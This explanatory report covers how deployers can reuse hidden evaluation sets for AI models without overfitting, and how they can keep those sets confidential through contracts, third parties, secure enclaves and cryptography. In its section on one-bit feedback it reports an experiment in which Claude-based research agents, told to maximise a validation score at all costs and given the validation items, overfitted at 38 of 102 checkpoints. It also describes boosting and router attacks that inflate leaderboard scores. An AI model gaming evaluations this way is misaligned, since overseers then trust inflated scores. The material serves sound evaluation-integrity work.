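A developer whose model falls short learns only that it fell short. In the boosting attack, the developer would learn nothing more from most of the random lists, because few would set a record, and records become rarer as the best score rises. With a step of 5 points, there can be at most about 20 improvements, however many models the developer submits.

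Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the published best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), even if the developer is trying to overfit. This bound depends on the logarithm of *k* rather than its square root, which is a great improvement, but it is still weak for small sets. With 400 items and 50 submissions, the best choice of step guarantees only that the published score is within about 44 points of the truth. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack against a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's score was no further off than chance would explain, while the score under Kaggle's method was heavily inflated.

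They also devised a version that calculates the step from the results. It compares the new model with the previous best item by item, and publishes the new score only if the gain is larger than its standard error. Suppose a candidate passes 12 refund items that the previous best failed, and fails 4 that the previous best passed. The gain is 2 points and the standard error is about 1 point, so the retailer would publish the score. If the candidate gained 10 items and lost 7, the gain would be only 0.75 points and the retailer would repeat the old score. On 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition about photo quality, this version produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method, so participants would have lost little useful information.

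Two later papers describe limits of the Ladder that matter to a retailer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small, and a set of 400 items may well be small enough. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items the Ladder requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a developer has five teams, each with its own running best score, the retailer could therefore need a set five times as large.

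### One bit for each submission

A retailer can release even less by keeping the scores to itself and telling the developer only whether the new model beat the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this one-bit version of the Ladder in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*.

This lets the retailer count every model the process could have produced. Suppose the retailer allows 50 submissions and will stop after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible patterns. Since the developer learns nothing about the items except the pattern, each pattern leads to one model. The retailer needs a margin of error wide enough to cover all 14 million models at once.

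In general, let *T* be the maximum number of submissions and *N*ⱼ = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1) the number of patterns that end at the *j*-th improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score at every improvement is within

εⱼ = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*))

of the true pass rate, where the δⱼ add up to at most δ. With *T* = 50, at most seven improvements and an overall error probability of 5% shared equally among them (δⱼ = 0.05/7), the margins are:

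| Improvement | Possible patterns | Margin with 400 items | Margin with 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 8.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Third | 1,176 | 12.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Fifth | 211,876 | 15.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Seventh | about 14 million | 16.6 points | 4.7 points |

If the developer received the full score, each submission could return any of 401 values, and the same argument would give a margin of about 61 points for the fiftieth model. One-bit feedback reduces the margin to 16.6 points, which is still wide. The retailer would need about 4,400 items to reduce it to 5 points. Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter formula for pass-or-fail results. Under that formula, a model that scores 84% at its seventh improvement has a true pass rate between about 70% and 94%.

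The retailer has to choose both limits before testing starts. If it waited to see how many improvements occurred and then chose the limits that gave the narrowest margin, the guarantee would not hold.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether a developer can still improve a model with so little information, using research agents built on Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets, covering census records, gene expression, film reviews, two image-classification tasks, image generation, human preferences between answers, and ordinary text. After each attempt, the agents received a numerical score in some runs and only the one-bit answer in others. On held-out data, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. Most useful changes apparently had effects large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

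Even the agents that saw numerical scores did not noticeably overfit. Bertran and colleagues think this is because good training methods are simple to describe. When another agent compressed a successful method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, a fresh agent without access to the validation data came within 5% of the original result in 93% of cases. A prompt that short cannot encode the quirks of thousands of test items. However, each validation set had at least 5,000 examples, many more than the retailer's, so the agents had fewer chance patterns to exploit.

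The agents did overfit in a separate experiment, in which Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise the validation score at all costs and let them read the validation examples. For some datasets, the researchers also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result in relative terms. This shows what agents may do if a developer gives them the items and tells them to raise the score. It does not measure how often scores alone cause overfitting, because the agents had mostly trained on the validation examples.

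Fresh agents that received a summary of at most 128 tokens failed to match any of the 38 inflated results, and they also fell short at 6 of the 64 other checkpoints. A developer could check its work for the retailer in the same way, by having a second team repeat the training method without seeing the set or its scores.

### Reassuring evidence from older tests

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years with surprisingly little harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that had guided research for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and recent models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

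The pattern across models suggests that the drop, though it resembles overfitting, has another cause. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old images, the later models should have lost the most on the new ones. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the better models lost less. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by selecting only the easiest images from their pool.

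*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could check their progress on a public ranking throughout each competition, but a separate private test set, used only once, decided the winners. Comparing the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

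In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image, signal and language tasks, choosing settings such as the learning rate by either validation or test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy inflated the results on every task, but usually by less than other sources of chance variation, such as how they split the data. The rankings barely changed when every model was tuned the same way.

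The result is less reassuring if only one developer has tuned its model to the hidden set. If one developer has received 50 scores from the retailer and a rival has received none, the retailer should compare their models on items that neither has been tested on.

Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary reuse does so little damage because researchers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the old best are in effect running the Ladder themselves, even if the leaderboard publishes every score. Bertran and colleagues review another explanation, that competing models often make the same mistakes, so testing many of them amounts to fewer independent tests than there are models. Both explanations are plausible for a developer that watches a single total score.

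### Tests with many criteria

The Ladder's protection depends on having one definition of "best". Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied tests that score models on several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. Suppose three versions of the refund assistant have these failure rates:

| Version | Large claims | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
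| A | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 2% | 16% |

Version A is best for a user who cares only about large claims, C for one who cares only about tone, and B for one who weights the two equally. Each version sets a record under some weighting, so the leaderboard releases new information for each one. With more criteria, a much longer series of models can set records this way, and each record may partly reflect luck on the hidden items.

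Allouah and Duchi asked how many items a test needs to track the best score accurately, for any weighting of *d* criteria, while a developer submits *k* models and adapts to the results. For fixed *d*, the required size grows in proportion to log *k*. Once *d* reaches a constant multiple of log *k*, it grows in proportion to √*k*, as it would if the developer had to get an accurate answer to every question they chose to ask. Between these two cases, the effect of adaptation on the required size grows exponentially with *d*.

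The difference is large for a set that is used for a long time. When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, log *k* doubles but √*k* grows tenfold. The √*k* requirement remains even if the leaderboard withholds the scores and only shows a model that is approximately the best under each weighting.

To see whether this matters on real tests, Allouah and Duchi attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked two models and built thousands of "routers", which send each question to one model or the other at random. As in the boosting attack, they combined the most promising routers by majority vote. They compared single-score feedback, which revealed a router's total only when it set a new record, with multi-criteria feedback, which revealed a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them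 and better on at least one.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, multi-criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
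| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile over 250 trials, so it shows bad cases rather than typical ones. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router came first on the held-out items in any trial.

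LiveBench, with only 204 reused items, is the closest in size to the retailer's set. The attack used 2,048 submissions on it, compared with 32,768 on each of the others. Even with single-score feedback, about three-quarters of the LiveBench trials ended with a false winner. A small set is therefore vulnerable to a determined attacker whichever kind of feedback submitters get.

Allouah and Duchi also tried releasing results only when a model improved by a clear margin. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point reduced the rate of false winners to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rate further but eventually hid real improvements.

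Allouah and Duchi say they leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary model development. Their theorem concerns the worst case, and no honest developer would submit thousands of random routers. But automated research could bring ordinary practice somewhat closer to the attack. The agents that Bertran and colleagues tested made up to several hundred attempts at each task, and an agent has no particular reason to ignore small improvements on one criterion.

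### Rubrics and category scores as feedback

A deployer's evaluation set usually produces the kind of feedback Allouah and Duchi warn about. If the retailer reports all five checks in the refund set separately for each of the four types of request, the developer receives 20 numbers per submission instead of one. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so the retailer can't use it to work out whether 20 criteria are too many for 50 submissions, but the attacks succeeded with between five and ten criteria.

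Category scores are also based on fewer items. The retailer requires a model to pass all 20 items on large claims, and a model with a true pass rate of 80% on such claims would do so about 1.2% of the time. If the developer submitted 50 equally good models with independent errors, there would be a 44% chance that at least one met the requirement by luck. The retailer would then adopt an assistant that mishandles one large claim in five.

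The retailer's fixed weights offer some protection as long as it reports only the weighted total, because there is then one ranking and the Ladder's reasoning applies. If it also sends the breakdown, the developer can reweight the numbers however it likes. If the retailer wants to report more, it could answer separate questions from a fixed list, such as whether a model is the best so far on large claims. Allouah and Duchi show that when each comparison uses a single criterion, the penalty reaches the √*k* scale only if there are about as many criteria as submissions.

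A developer still needs to see individual failures to learn what the retailer wants. The retailer can share half of its set for that purpose, along with full transcripts and rubric scores for those items. For the withheld half, it should return one bit per submission, or nothing until the end.

### Testing many variants in private

Developers can also overstate a model's quality by testing many variants and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test unreleased models privately and choose which scores to make public. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard.

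Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, because users keep writing new ones. The winner's curse still applies, since each score comes from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, so a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the versions.

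Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes with the companies the team criticised. The team disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on their opinion of anyone's conduct. They recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three.

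A retailer faces the same problem if a developer tests 27 models on the retailer's hidden set and then quotes the best score in a sales presentation. The retailer should record every submission, even if it publishes none of them, and consider how many models were tested when it interprets the best score.

### Limits, fresh items and a final test

Given this research, the retailer can set a limit on submissions in advance and apply it to the developer as a whole, so that several teams cannot each use a full allowance. It should also count its own tests, because the highest score among 30 system prompts owes as much to luck as the highest score among a developer's 30 checkpoints.

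In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this form of the winner's curse. When users search for a better prompt with the same items they use to report its score, the score can be too optimistic, which can even change whether they judge the tuned prompt to be better than the default. To avoid this, they finish the search, freeze a shortlist of candidates and then evaluate it on separate items. They split these items repeatedly, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure performance. A retailer with one finished prompt can run it once on items not used in the search.

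Replacing items regularly limits how long anyone can fit a model to them. The retailer could draw 100 new requests from its conversations each month and retire the oldest 100, so no item stays in the hidden set for more than four months. It could then give the developer the retired items with full explanations. But LiveBench refreshes its questions regularly, and the attack on a single snapshot of it still worked. The retailer therefore also needs to limit submissions between replacements.

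New items also make scores harder to compare over time. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original tests, but their new ones were still harder. If the assistant scores 84% on this month's items and a new version scores 80% on next month's, the score may have dropped because the requests were harder, not because the assistant got worse. The retailer should run both versions on the new items before blaming the developer.

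The strongest protection is a final set that nobody uses during development. Kaggle decides its competitions this way. A retailer could set aside 400 items and run them once, after the developer has chosen the model to release. The margin of 6.8 points then applies, because nobody used those items to choose the model.

The retailer can reuse the final set if it reveals little about the results. Suppose it uses the same 400 items for five successive releases and tells the developer only "accepted" or "rejected" each time. The first model cannot depend on the items, but each later model can depend on the verdicts before it, so the number of possible models doubles with each release, from one at the first to 16 at the fifth. That makes at most 31 possible models in total (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), and Hoeffding's inequality covers all of them with a margin of about 9.4 points. If the retailer also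 sent the developer the failed items after each rejection, this calculation would no longer hold, and the retailer would need a new final set for the next release.

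## Keeping a shared evaluation set confidential

A final test set protects the retailer only while the developer cannot read it. But testing a model through the API sends every shopper's message and the policy text in every prompt through the developer's servers. To keep the items hidden, the retailer can rely on the developer's promises, have somebody else run the test, or use hardware or cryptography that lets a model answer requests its developer cannot read. Each option also limits what the developer can learn about the behaviour the retailer wants.

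### What each side has to protect

The retailer's file contains requests from real customers, and a reader might recognise some of those customers even after the retailer has removed names and addresses. It also contains trade rules, such as the $100 limit and the signs of fraud that staff look for, and it is valuable as a test. These need different kinds of protection. A stranger invades a customer's privacy just by reading the record. An employee of the developer who learns the $100 limit does little damage unless shoppers or rivals hear of it. The test can lose its value without anyone reading it, if an automated process copies the items into training data.

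The developer mainly has to protect the model's weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training. Developers also keep details of a model's design secret. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal part of its design. The retailer therefore can't expect a copy of Claude or Gemini to test on its own computers.

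Bucknall and colleagues say that a privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if each side needs something the other wants to keep private. They were writing about independent evaluators, such as government institutes, and they note that a developer may have no explicit need to see an evaluator's items. But a developer that hopes to learn from the retailer does need to see the items, or at least something derived from them. A safeguard that suits an independent evaluator may therefore be too strict for a deployer.

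Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a Microsoft Research project on private testing, classify the options by whom the two sides have to trust. Applied to the retailer, their five arrangements look like this:

| Arrangement | Who can read the items | Who can read the weights | Whom or what the retailer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Retailer and developer | Developer | The developer |
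| Open-weight model on the retailer's computers | Retailer | Anyone | Nobody else |
| Third party runs the test | Retailer and third party | Developer and third party | The third party |
| Secure enclave | Retailer | Developer | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software in the enclave |
| Secure multi-party computation | Retailer | Developer | The cryptography, and usually the developer's willingness to follow the procedure |

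### Contracts, data retention and access limits

A written contract is the cheapest safeguard. A bare promise not to train on the items leaves a lot open, because a developer can also use them to choose between checkpoints or to write similar practice tasks. The retailer's contract should settle at least these points:

- which uses it permits, with separate answers for training on the items, writing similar tasks, comparing checkpoints and quoting scores in public
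- who at the developer may open the file, and whether the developer logs each access
- when the developer must delete the file, its copies and any tasks derived from it
- whether the retailer may give the same items to a rival developer
- whether either company may reveal the arrangement.

The retailer may never discover a breach, because the methods for detecting leaked items often fail. The contract still gives the developer's staff a rule to follow and makes a breach expensive if a whistleblower reports it.

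Some developers also offer zero data retention, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify that a developer keeps to it. The organisers of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests were similarly cautious, testing OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and keeping their fully private set away from commercial APIs. Google maintains that no-logging rules and contracts have long kept outsiders' test prompts confidential (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

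Access limits, such as passwords and a short list of permitted readers, mostly prevent accidents. They do not stop a permitted reader from using the file in a way its writers did not expect.

### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, is the best-known example of a confidential evaluation set. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train on them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put the problems into online editing tools.

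On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025, a LessWrong post complained that many contributors had never heard of OpenAI's involvement. It also repeated a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Within days, the business press had picked up the story (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

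Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions of all but a holdout set.
- Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch AI was still finishing the holdout set of 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too, but would receive only the statements, not the solutions.
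- Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its role. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu told critics on LessWrong that there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. He admitted that Epoch AI had made a mistake by not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors who was paying. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and had not told them which one. It promised to inform future contributors about funding and data access before they started.

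Besiroglu's reply described the holdout set as a safeguard that OpenAI had not seen, which suggested that the set was ready to use. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, made clear that it was still being developed. He believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

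Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems would have been a weak check. If OpenAI had seen the other 250 and o3 scored 25% on them, the difference between that score and the holdout score would have a standard error of about 6.7 points. Only a holdout score of about 14% or lower would show, at the usual 5% level, that the first score was inflated.

Some commenters asked for the training ban in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help, because nobody outside could check compliance and people often fail to notice that they are training on test data. Other commenters thought a training ban missed the main risk, which is that a company that can run the test whenever it likes can use the scores to compare small experimental models and improve its methods without training on the problems. If Epoch AI had kept the problems and graded only finished models, OpenAI would have received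 only occasional scores. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no evidence in the dispute contradicts the denial.

The roles here were partly the reverse of the retailer's. OpenAI paid for and owned FrontierMath, so Epoch AI was the one bound to secrecy. A deployer that lets a developer pay for its evaluation set could likewise be barred from showing the items to a rival developer or telling its own customers who has them. One commenter on LessWrong did not mind OpenAI's access but objected to Epoch AI concealing it, and thought some contributors would have refused to take part if they had known. Shoppers might also object if they learned only afterwards that a developer had their complaints in a test file.

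### Third parties that run the test

A deployer and a developer that do not trust each other can give the test to someone they both trust. For example, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a service from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which developers volunteer models for testing on data they have not seen, inside an isolated environment that NIST controls.

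Giving the evaluation set to a third party keeps the items from the developer only if the third party also runs the model. A consultant who tests Gemini through Google's API still sends Google every prompt. The developer therefore has to trust the third party with the model's weights, and Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up that much control.

For some models, a deployer can get part of the benefit by buying access through a cloud company. The retailer could run its hidden items on Claude through Amazon at ordinary prices, but it would have to trust Amazon instead of Anthropic. It should first check that the model is not one of the Covered Models, whose data Anthropic may keep.

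### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave reduces how much anyone has to trust the owner of a computer. It is a protected area in which a program can work on data that the computer's operator cannot read. No practical method yet exists for running a large model on encrypted data, so the chip has to decrypt the data to work on them. It does this only inside the protected area, and it encrypts everything it writes to memory.

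An enclave must also prove what software it is running, or a dishonest operator could offer the retailer an imitation that copied its items. This proof is called attestation. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use these tools for a test that keeps secrets on both sides. For the retailer and a developer, the procedure would run as follows:

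1. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts an enclave with software they have both agreed on. The chip creates a new key for encrypting memory, which it destroys when the enclave stops. The party that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next layer before handing over control. Nobody can slip in a different program without changing a hash.
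3. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed report includes a random number that the retailer has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It also includes a public key that belongs to this enclave alone.
4. The retailer and the developer each check the manufacturer's certificate and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. If any hash is wrong, they send nothing.
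5. The retailer encrypts its items and graders so that only this enclave can read them, and the developer does the same with its weights. Each can first supply a fake version so that the other can write code that fits.
6. Both sides review and approve the code. The enclave then runs the model on the items.
7. The enclave sends the results to whichever side the agreement names, and shuts down.

Language models run mostly on graphics processors, which are separate from the main chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the protection has to cover these processors too. Some newer ones, such as NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data inside their own protected memory.

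Attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is safe. An enclave could correctly attest that it was running the approved code even if that code sent every item to the developer. So the retailer has to read the developer's code, or find someone who can, but that code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide passages of its code if an automatic check confirms that those passages call only functions from an approved list. The list could include a function that multiplies matrices, but not one that opens a network connection.

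The retailer's set would be harder to run this way than a list of questions. The order database, the tools and the simulated shopper would all have to run inside the enclave, because a shopper running on another company's API would send the conversation outside. An open-weight model could simulate the shopper.

Researchers have also extracted secrets from earlier enclave designs by measuring how long operations took or by causing faults in the hardware. Trask and colleagues describe the remaining risk as collusion between the cloud company and the chip maker to read the data. A software flaw or a leak of the manufacturer's key could also expose the data.

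### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It lets two parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing that data to each other. The usual example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

A simple version splits each secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose the retailer's number is 64, the developer's is 12, and all sums keep only the last two digits. The retailer picks 91 at random, keeps it, and sends the developer 73, because 91 + 73 = 164, which becomes 64. The developer splits 12 into 40 and 72, sends 40 and keeps 72. The retailer adds its two shares and gets 31 (91 + 40), and the developer gets 45 (73 + 72). They add these results and get 76, the sum of 64 and 12. The developer learned nothing from the 73, since any number from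 0 to 99 was equally likely.

Anyone who knows the sum of two numbers and one of the numbers can work out the other. The method hides everything except what the result reveals, so the parties still have to choose a result that is safe to release, such as a score across 400 items.

Multiplication is harder than addition because each side's shares have to be multiplied by the other's, so the two computers must exchange extra messages. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word. Rajore and colleagues measured the cost in 2024 by testing Llama2-7B, a small open-weight model, on 5,153 passages of text from the Lambada test:

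| Method | Time per passage | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer run by a trusted third party | 0.0530 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure enclave | 0.0535 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 gigabytes |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 gigabytes |

The enclave added about 1% to the test's running time, while cryptography made the test about 230 times slower. Rajore and colleagues call the cryptographic overhead "tractable", which is fair for short passages and a small model. They timed passages of 100 tokens, but the retailer's set requires 1,200 attempts of about 5,500 tokens each. If the time grew only in proportion to the length, the set would take about an hour in the enclave and more than nine days with cryptography. A current model would take much longer because it is far larger and writes its answers one token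 at a time.

The system they used also assumes that both sides run the agreed procedure honestly and that the retailer knows the model's design, though not its weights. Some protocols don't assume honesty. The overhead figures are from 2024, and overhead has been falling, but for testing large language models the enclave is currently the realistic choice.

A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used it in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* to prove that a stated score came from a model whose weights have a particular hash. The developer could later prove that a reply to a shopper came from the same weights. This would stop a developer from testing one model and selling another, which the other safeguards do not prevent. But the demonstrations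 used public test data and very small models, so for now the method does not protect the retailer's items or a test of a frontier model.

### The double-blind pilots

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports an early trial of enclaves in 2024. Staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, software for this purpose. The trial used only public materials, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Claude and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's test. The evaluator could also see the model's design. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was computing and data transfer.

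In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, meaning that Google could not see the test items and the evaluators could not see the weights. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and by then fairly old one. Two organisations tested it separately:

- AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them.
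- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives a slowdown of less than 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. The report doesn't include test scores, the money spent or the staff time required, but it identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

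The report describes what AVERI still had to take on trust. AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran Gemini, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it with open components would have been too much work. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy to confirm the hashes. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

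Google was therefore the developer, the cloud company and the verifier. An enclave is meant to protect users from the company that operates the machine, and here that company also owned the model. The arrangement still made accidental logging of the prompts unlikely, and a deliberate breach would have required Google to deceive its partners about code that many of its engineers worked on. But it fell some way short of giving AVERI a guarantee that did not depend on Google. A retailer could improve on it by renting the machine from a different cloud company and having an independent service check the attestation.

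Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one processor, but the largest models need many, and the connections between those processors have to be protected too. Trask and colleagues list this as their next step.

In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed an agreement with OpenMined to research how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the test has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST mentions tests that predict how systems will perform in real deployments, which is close to what a deployer wants. The agreement does not oblige any developer to take part.

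### Use by commercial customers

The double-blind pilots served outside organisations that evaluate models. No commercial customer of a language-model developer seems to have announced that it shared an evaluation set through an enclave. The equipment is available, though, since Google markets its enclaves to ordinary cloud customers (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*).

Medicine has come closest to doing this. Hospitals want to check companies' models before using them, but may not hand over their patient records. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* describes testing a chest X-ray model using two-party cryptography. According to UCSF's *Fostering health AI development with confidential computing*, a university collaboration in California on enclaves for clinical algorithms became the company BeeKeeperAI.

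In August 2026, Google and MLCommons made MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, available in Google's enclaves. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that researchers were already using it to test brain tumour models on private scans from several countries. One model in this work reached 95% accuracy at one institution but only 63% at another.

A developer that received these two figures would know that its model fails at the second hospital. The cause might be a different scanner, different patients or a different way of marking tumours, but the developer could not work out which from the scores. The 63% score is enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, but somebody has to look at the scans for the developer to repair it.

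### How much to release

The retailer faces the same conflict, because the more completely it hides its test items, the less developers can learn from them. Independent evaluators can accept this more easily because they mainly want a trustworthy measurement. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a developer who knows a test's method may tune its model to that method, and they compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars reduced their emissions only when they detected an official test.

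Bucknall and colleagues also report an objection from Anthropic. After the group now called METR audited one of its models, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more problems if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could get many of the same benefits if developers gave them more information about the model. This answer is less useful to a deployer, because the retailer could learn everything about Claude without telling Anthropic how it wants refunds handled.

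Suppose the refund assistant passes 336 of the 400 items. Among its 64 failures are 25 valid small claims that it refused because it counted the return period from the day of the order. The retailer could release any of the following:

| What the retailer releases | What the developer can learn | What the retailer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Total: 336 of 400 | Whether this version beats the last | Almost nothing |
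| Category scores, including 200 of 240 for small valid claims | Which kinds of request go wrong | Its categories and the assistant's weak points |
| Written description: "counts from the order date, not the delivery date" | The mistake, if the retailer has diagnosed it correctly | Any rule that the description mentions |
| 200 items with transcripts and graders | The rules and priorities that those items cover | Those items in full, and hints about the rest |

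A total score is useful for choosing between finished versions, but it can hide an important difference. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. Similarly, a refund assistant could have a good total score but do badly with shoppers who write in Portuguese.

Category scores can reveal such a gap if somebody thought of the category beforehand. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, AILuminate gives each system an overall grade and one for each hazard, on a five-point scale from "Poor" upwards. A developer with a poor grade for one hazard knows where to start without seeing any hidden prompts. In the refund example, the developer would learn that the assistant fails 40 small valid claims, but not that 25 of these failures had one cause and the other 15 had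 different ones. Category scores also make overfitting easier when the developer tests many versions.

A developer can learn far more from a written description than from a number. A description is nearly ideal for the return-period fault, because the rule is already on the retailer's website. If a rule is secret, the retailer can describe the missing skill instead. For example, it could write that the assistant "noticed a warning sign listed in the policy but paid anyway in 9 of 12 cases". The developer could then write tasks in which a model has to act on other kinds of warnings, without learning which signs the retailer looks for.

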